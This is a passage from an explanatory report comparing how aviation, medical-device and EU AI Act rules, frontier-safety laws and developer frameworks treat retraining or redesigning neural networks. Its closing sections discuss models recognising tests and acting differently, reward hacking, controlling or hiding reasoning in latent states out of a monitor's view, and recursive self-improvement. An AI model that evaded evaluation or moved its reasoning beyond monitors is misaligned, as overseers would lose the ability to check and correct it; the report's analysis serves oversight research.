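EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise from a distance or not at all. Including reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a network by trial and error and freeze it before release. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that the declared operating conditions now serve as a "proxy" for traceability, so developers show that an output occurred within conditions the system can handle instead of showing which rule produced it, as they once did.

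The industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, was also unpublished in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The earlier target was June 2026, but a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The draft covers only networks that do not adapt in service, that learned from labeled examples, and that perform functions at level C or below.

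Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft because it concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the deployed network. The FAA wants measurements of the trained model itself, such as its expected error and how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. Evidence about the process can partly remain valid after retraining, because the developer can follow the same process again. Measurements of the trained model apply to one set of weights, so the developer would have to repeat them after an update.

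### The US plan for changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to medical device law in 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a public briefing on the December version, explains a plan's three parts.

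The *description of modifications* specifies each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The *modification protocol* gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change. The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

Suppose a company sells a network that flags possible tumors in chest X-rays. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners, whose images look slightly different. Its plan might contain the following:

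- **Description:** retrain the network once a year with images from new scanner models, keeping the architecture the same.
- **Protocol:** test each version on 2,000 new images, and release it only if it finds at least 94% of the tumors and raises no more false alarms than before.
- **Impact assessment:** better results on new scanners could hide worse results on old ones, so report the results for each scanner model separately.

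If the plan describes an update, and the company followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria, the company documents the change and can release it without a new submission to FDA. If the retrained network finds only 93% of the tumors, it fails those criteria, and the company cannot use the plan to release it.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper introduced the idea of such plans and illustrates their limits with software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. A plan could cover retraining the software to reduce false alarms, but a new claim that it predicts instability 15 minutes in advance would fall outside a plan that had not included it, even if the same data supported the claim.

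The plan is optional and applies to one version of the device. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must file a new submission and establish the plan again for the modified device. If a company seeks clearance by comparing its product with an approved device, FDA requires it to use the version from before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes could shift the standard of comparison without a new review.

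#### Architecture in the FDA guidance

The guidance mentions architectures mainly in its definition of tuning. In this phase of training, which comes before testing, the manufacturer evaluates a small number of trained candidates and may compare different architectures or training settings. Machine-learning researchers call this phase "validation", but the guidance does not use that word for it because in medical device regulation it means showing that the finished device meets its users' needs.

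Under this definition, a search program may compare as many designs as the manufacturer likes on the tuning data, but the test data must stay out of the comparison. The definition does not give permission to replace the architecture after approval. The three parts of a plan are general enough to describe such a replacement, but FDA expects specific modifications, each with its own methods and criteria. A plan to adopt whatever design a search finds next year is unlikely to be specific enough. A choice among three named designs, each to be tested in the same way, would be easier to defend. Both judgments are inferences, and FDA's reviewers decide case by case.

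### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies across many industries and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples, including safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

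A later change triggers a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A new architecture or a new set of weights is therefore not automatically a substantial modification.

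Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also describe how the system will remain compliant as it changes. Article 15 requires safeguards in such systems against feedback loops, in which a network's own biased outputs become its later training data.

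The exemption resembles the American plan, but the check on it can be weaker. The FDA reviews a plan before authorizing it. Under the Act, the provider does its own conformity assessment for most of the listed high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic, so no outside body has to agree in advance that the planned changes are safe.

These rules do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

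A system already on the market on its application date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, so the test is how the change affects compliance and purpose, not whether it alters the architecture. Doubling a network's width without changing its outputs would probably not bring an old system under the Act, but retraining it for a new purpose could.

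Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft systems. EASA instead carries the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. Those requirements do not include the exemption in Article 43(4), so it does not allow aircraft systems to learn in flight.

### One classifier, four changes

A hypothetical example shows how the regimes differ. Three companies train the same image classifier architecture for different jobs. One classifier helps pilots recognize runways, another flags possible tumors in X-rays at American hospitals, and the third detects stopped vehicles for the operator of a European road tunnel. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply.

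| Change | Runway classifier (EASA guidance) | X-ray classifier (FDA) | Tunnel classifier (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same design | **Stated:** retrain offline and use a controlled change process. **Inferred:** repeat the training records and tests, but keep the architecture description. | **Stated:** no new submission if the update follows an authorized plan. | **Stated:** no new assessment if the provider planned the change, or if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. |
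| Doubled width, same function | **Inferred:** revise the architecture description and test on the onboard computer. Some earlier results may count. | **Inferred:** usually an internal record is enough. | **Inferred:** not a substantial modification. The provider updates the technical documentation. |
| Replacement found by a search | **Inferred:** reuse the data and repeat the rest, with fresh test images if the search used the old ones. | **Stated:** a change outside the plan usually needs a new submission. **Inferred:** a plan could cover it only in narrow, specified terms. | **Inferred:** a new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance, which is likely. |
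| Learning in service | **Stated:** not accepted. | **Stated:** a plan may include automatic changes. **Inferred:** each update would have to pass the plan's tests before use. | **Stated:** possible, and changes determined in advance need no new assessment. |

Most of the inferences are in the two middle rows, where the architecture changes. The requirements depend mainly on what a system does, what it is for and whether its maker planned the change. An engineer who changes a network's design but not its function or purpose has to reason from rules written for other kinds of change.

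EASA requires developers to identify every transformation of a trained model and check its effect on behavior and performance. Its examples, such as pruning and converting the numbers to a simpler format, make a network smaller or reduce the computation it needs. Doubling the network while preserving its function is also a transformation of a trained model. A developer could cite the identical outputs to justify reusing the old test results and proofs.

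An enlarged network that produces identical outputs can still produce them too late. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the multiplications between hidden layers. If the runway classifier took 40 milliseconds per image and computing time grew in proportion, the enlarged version would take about 160 milliseconds and miss a limit of 100. EASA lists the longest possible running time among the requirements for implementation, so the developer has to measure it again. The same delay would hardly matter for an X-ray that a doctor reads an hour later. The enlargement also improves the network only through further training, and once that begins, the developer has to account for new weights as well as a new design.

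Planning a searched replacement in advance may not keep it from counting as a substantial modification. An EU provider could write into its initial assessment that it will search for a better architecture every year, which would make the replacement a planned change and so, under the definition, not a substantial modification. But an authority could reasonably reject a plan that vague, because it gives little detail on how the system will stay compliant. The exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4) is also worded for systems that continue to learn, so a provider that replaces one frozen network with another would have to rely on the general definition.

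### Whether freezing keeps a system safe

The first argument for freezing a network is that tests, certificates and incident reports all describe a particular network, and they lose value when it changes. If 500 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 500 different networks, and a thousand safe hours on one would be weak evidence about the others. Investigators would also need to recover the exact weights in use at the moment of an accident. SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software, and that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

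Continued learning can also cause forgetting, reduce plasticity and invalidate certificates. An update that improves the average result can make a rare and dangerous case worse, and if the network learns in flight, nobody has time to look for that case.

But a frozen network can become less safe when its operating environment and data move away from the conditions in which it was trained, which EASA calls model drift. Suppose the runway classifier is wrong on 1% of clear images and 10% of snowy ones. If 2% of its landings are in snow, it is wrong on 1.18% of images overall. If the airline then opens northern routes and the share of snowy landings rises to 20%, the error rate more than doubles to 2.8%.

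Strict approval rules can delay safety fixes. If every update requires a full review, a manufacturer has a reason to leave a known weakness in place or to save up corrections for one large release. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plan is meant to reduce this burden by settling the methods and criteria in advance. It helps only with changes that someone foresaw, which seldom include the fix for a sudden new hazard.

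EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive both to changed operating conditions and to model updates. Combining a frozen network with monitoring and planned offline retraining partly addresses both risks. Monitoring can detect that conditions have left the approved range, and the system can then hand the task back to a person while developers retrain and retest the network. Learning in service has a clear advantage only if conditions change faster than developers can retrain and retest, and the system cannot simply stop. Few applications in the scope of today's aviation approvals seem to meet both criteria, because a pilot or controller is available to take over. Freezing will be harder to justify for the advanced automation in Proposed Issue 03, where there may be nobody to take over.

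## How rules for frontier AI models treat a change of design

No certificate covers the whole behavior of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Assessors judge how the model responds to questions and tasks, and their results describe one set of weights in one surrounding system. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a demanding test in which novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps toward a biological attack, with and without a model's help. The assessors measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

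A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, a weakness that proofs don't have. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the test environment looked fake. A test that worked on one model can therefore give misleading results on its successor.

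### Duties that start at a compute threshold

Lawmakers also had to decide which models need this scrutiny, and they mostly chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training as the trigger. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network forward and four to compute the slopes. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that process a given token count. The total is therefore roughly

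operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Operations | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it. |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. |
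| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a frontier model. Its developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified version. |

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Training it on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 10^24 operations, which puts it between the first two rows of the table.

Architecture plays a minor role in these laws. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the number of parameters, so a new design requires new documentation but does not in itself require new tests. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they decide that a model is "substantially modified", so they mostly decide how to treat a new architecture.

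### The one-third rule

When one company changes another's model, the Commission's guidelines use computation again to decide who is responsible. The company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Later work by the original provider belongs to the same model, however much computation it takes, so that provider's existing duties continue. (High-risk systems come under the separate test of substantial modification.)

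Suppose a company downloads a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, and doubles its size by copying units. The calculation is:

- original training: 6 × 30 billion × 600 billion = 1.08 × 10^23 operations
- one third of that: 3.6 × 10^22
- cost of each further token after doubling: 6 × 60 billion = 3.6 × 10^11
- tokens needed to reach the line: 3.6 × 10^22 / 3.6 × 10^11 = 100 billion

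Without the doubling, the company could train on 200 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. Copying and rescaling the weights to double the model takes perhaps 10^11 operations, less than one part in 100 billion of the permitted amount. A company could therefore publish the doubled model without becoming a provider under this rule. That seems reasonable as long as its outputs are identical to the original's.

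If the company does not know how much computation the original took, the guidelines instead use a third of the threshold for that kind of model. Here that is a third of 10^23, which the doubled model would reach after training on about 93 billion tokens.

Growth that is worth doing will usually exceed the threshold. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 60 billion parameters would train on 1.2 trillion tokens, twelve times the amount in the example. Wang and colleagues doubled the layers of their 17-billion-parameter model, then trained it on 300 billion more tokens. Each token took about twice as much compute as before, so the added training used about as much compute as all of the original training. An outside company doing the same would have become a provider a third of the way through the added training.

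Replacing parts of a trained model usually stays far below the one-third threshold. Puzzle, Bolmo and Jet-Nemotron needed between 0.3% and about 2% as many tokens as the pretraining of their parent models. A company could replace most of a model's attention layers, or convert it to take bytes instead of tokens as input, without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

The rule can also miss large changes in behavior. DeepSeek reports using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into R1, roughly 5% of the approximately 2.8 million it used to train V3. Yet R1 was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3. The rule would not have applied to DeepSeek, which made both models, but an outside company could have made the same change and stayed well below the one-third threshold.

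### How better methods weaken a threshold

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor.

Stronger evidence came in December 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.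 A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a regulatory trigger at 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. Lowering the threshold would help only for a limited time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress.

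OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. In November 2026 the company published the loss of its pretrained models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average of the probability the models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before then and by about 17% a year since.

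New architectures do not fully explain this acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly attributes it to two years of research taking effect at once, just as OpenAI caught up on delayed increases in scale. Neither account separates the effect of the architecture from the effects of the data, training method or model size.

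A threshold for one training run also leaves out the experiments that led to the design. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labor alone, such as by using AI agents, speeds progress up by a factor of 1.46. Doubling both gives a factor of 2. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should pay more attention to research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but SB 53 does leave out some of this compute. It counts only a model's training run and later modifications, and a company can use a lot of compute on small trials before either begins.

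The main defense of compute thresholds is that developers know in advance how much compute they will use. A test score exists only once there is a model to test, and by then the model may already be capable of harm. SK Telecom, for instance, fixed its computing budget before it settled the size of A.X K2. The AI Act uses this advance knowledge by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach 10^25 operations. The Act also allows the Commission to designate models below the threshold and to change the threshold as algorithms improve. Compute is therefore useful for deciding early which models need scrutiny, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

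### Limits based on loss

OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none cross a limit until researchers have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A better architecture would bring a model closer to the limit even if its training took no more computation. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes a remark by Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss a much better guide than compute alone because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

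Loss misses most of what happens after pretraining, however. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Kaplan's reply, which compares loss with an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

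Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine ability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside the companies, and a record of how much AI speeds up research. Most of these checks would also detect a change of design through its effects, but only after the developer had built the model.

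### What leads a company to test again

Developers' own safety frameworks fill some of the gaps in the law. The triggers in the 2025 editions show the main approaches.

| Framework | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | a new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold, a major change in how people can use a model, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |
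| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | a new frontier model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

None of these triggers refers to architecture. Effective compute comes closest, because it adjusts the number of operations for better methods. If a new design needs 10^25 operations to match what the old one did with 2 × 10^25, its effective compute is 2 × 10^25. Training the new design with twice as many operations as the old one would then be a fourfold increase in effective compute and trigger an assessment.

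The conversion is uncertain because the benefit of a design can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who measured the benefit only in small trials would underestimate the full-size model's effective compute and might skip a required assessment.

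Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports. The policy also has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company seemed to have already crossed this threshold. Because the threshold concerns AI's effect on the pace of research, it could apply when a model designs better architectures, even if its own architecture has not changed.

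### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Language models already search for new designs, so a model with an undetected fault could influence its successors before anyone has finished testing it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay to reduce this risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors without human oversight.

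The proposed law would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' abilities, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The trigger is again capability, so a model with a new architecture but ordinary abilities would not start a waiting period.

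Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and supposes that recursive self-improvement might take six more generations of models. Six such waits would add 84 days, whereas the proposed legal minimum would add 360 to 540. Amodei opposes a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

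Outsiders would also struggle to check that a company had waited. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. A search for a new architecture could be classified either way if the new design were both more capable and easier to monitor. Evaluators inside the company could inspect such cases, but they might have difficulty publishing their findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access, and METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

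### Tools fitted to one model's internals

Some evidence about a frontier model comes from interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside the network represent. One aim is to detect when a model gives an answer that is represented internally as false. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the list of numbers at one layer into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers label an entry by examining the texts that activate it.

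Such tools depend on the weights as well as the design, as the small XOR network shows. In the original version, h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 on the other three rows, so the probe "both inputs are on if h2 is above 0.5" is right on all four. The alternative weights also compute XOR correctly, but they have h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and the same probe is wrong for (0, 1) and (1, 1). No probe of the hidden layer could be right on all four rows, because both hidden units are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1).

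After retraining, engineers can still run an old interpretability tool, but they have to recheck its labels. A change of design may prevent them from running it at all. A sparse autoencoder built for lists of 4,096 numbers cannot accept lists of 8,192. If the wider network consists of exact copies, an engineer can give the tool one copy of the old list, and its labels hold until training resumes. Puzzle's replacement blocks return lists of the old length, so the old tool would run, though the numbers may have shifted. Tools that examine which earlier words a model attends to cannot be used on a recurrent layer because it has no attention.

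### Reasoning that people can read

Many developers also monitor the text a model writes while it works on a problem. This text is informative partly because a fixed-depth transformer has to write down intermediate results when a problem takes many successive steps. In the shell game, a monitor could check the arrangement the model writes down after each swap.

A different design can remove the need for a model to write out its reasoning in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model to feed its last hidden state into the next step instead of turning it into a word. On a logic task that required planning, it answered 97.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it scored lower than written reasoning, at 34.1% against 42.9%.

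A hidden state can carry far more information than a word. Prelude 9B has a vocabulary of 262,145 entries, so one token carries at most about 18 bits. Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits, about 3,600 times as many. Training would probably use only part of that capacity, but a monitor would have no words to read. Recurrent layers are a smaller step away from written reasoning, since those in *Olmo Hybrid* can track a series of swaps while reading it, without writing anything.

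Keeping the same architecture does not guarantee readable reasoning either. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. An assessor therefore has to test, for each new set of weights, how much of the model's reasoning appears in the text. For a design that reasons in hidden states, the assessor has to find another source of evidence.

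Such a change could easily fall outside the compute rules. Hao and colleagues started from an existing pretrained model, and if their method worked on a large one, the conversion might need far less than a third of the original computation. The frameworks' capability triggers might not apply either, if the converted model scored no higher than before. Google DeepMind does acknowledge the problem in its framework. It treats automated monitoring of written reasoning as an early safeguard and expects to need others once models can reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor. OpenAI gives developing a successor to such monitors as an example of a milestone that developers should reach before crossing the first common limit.
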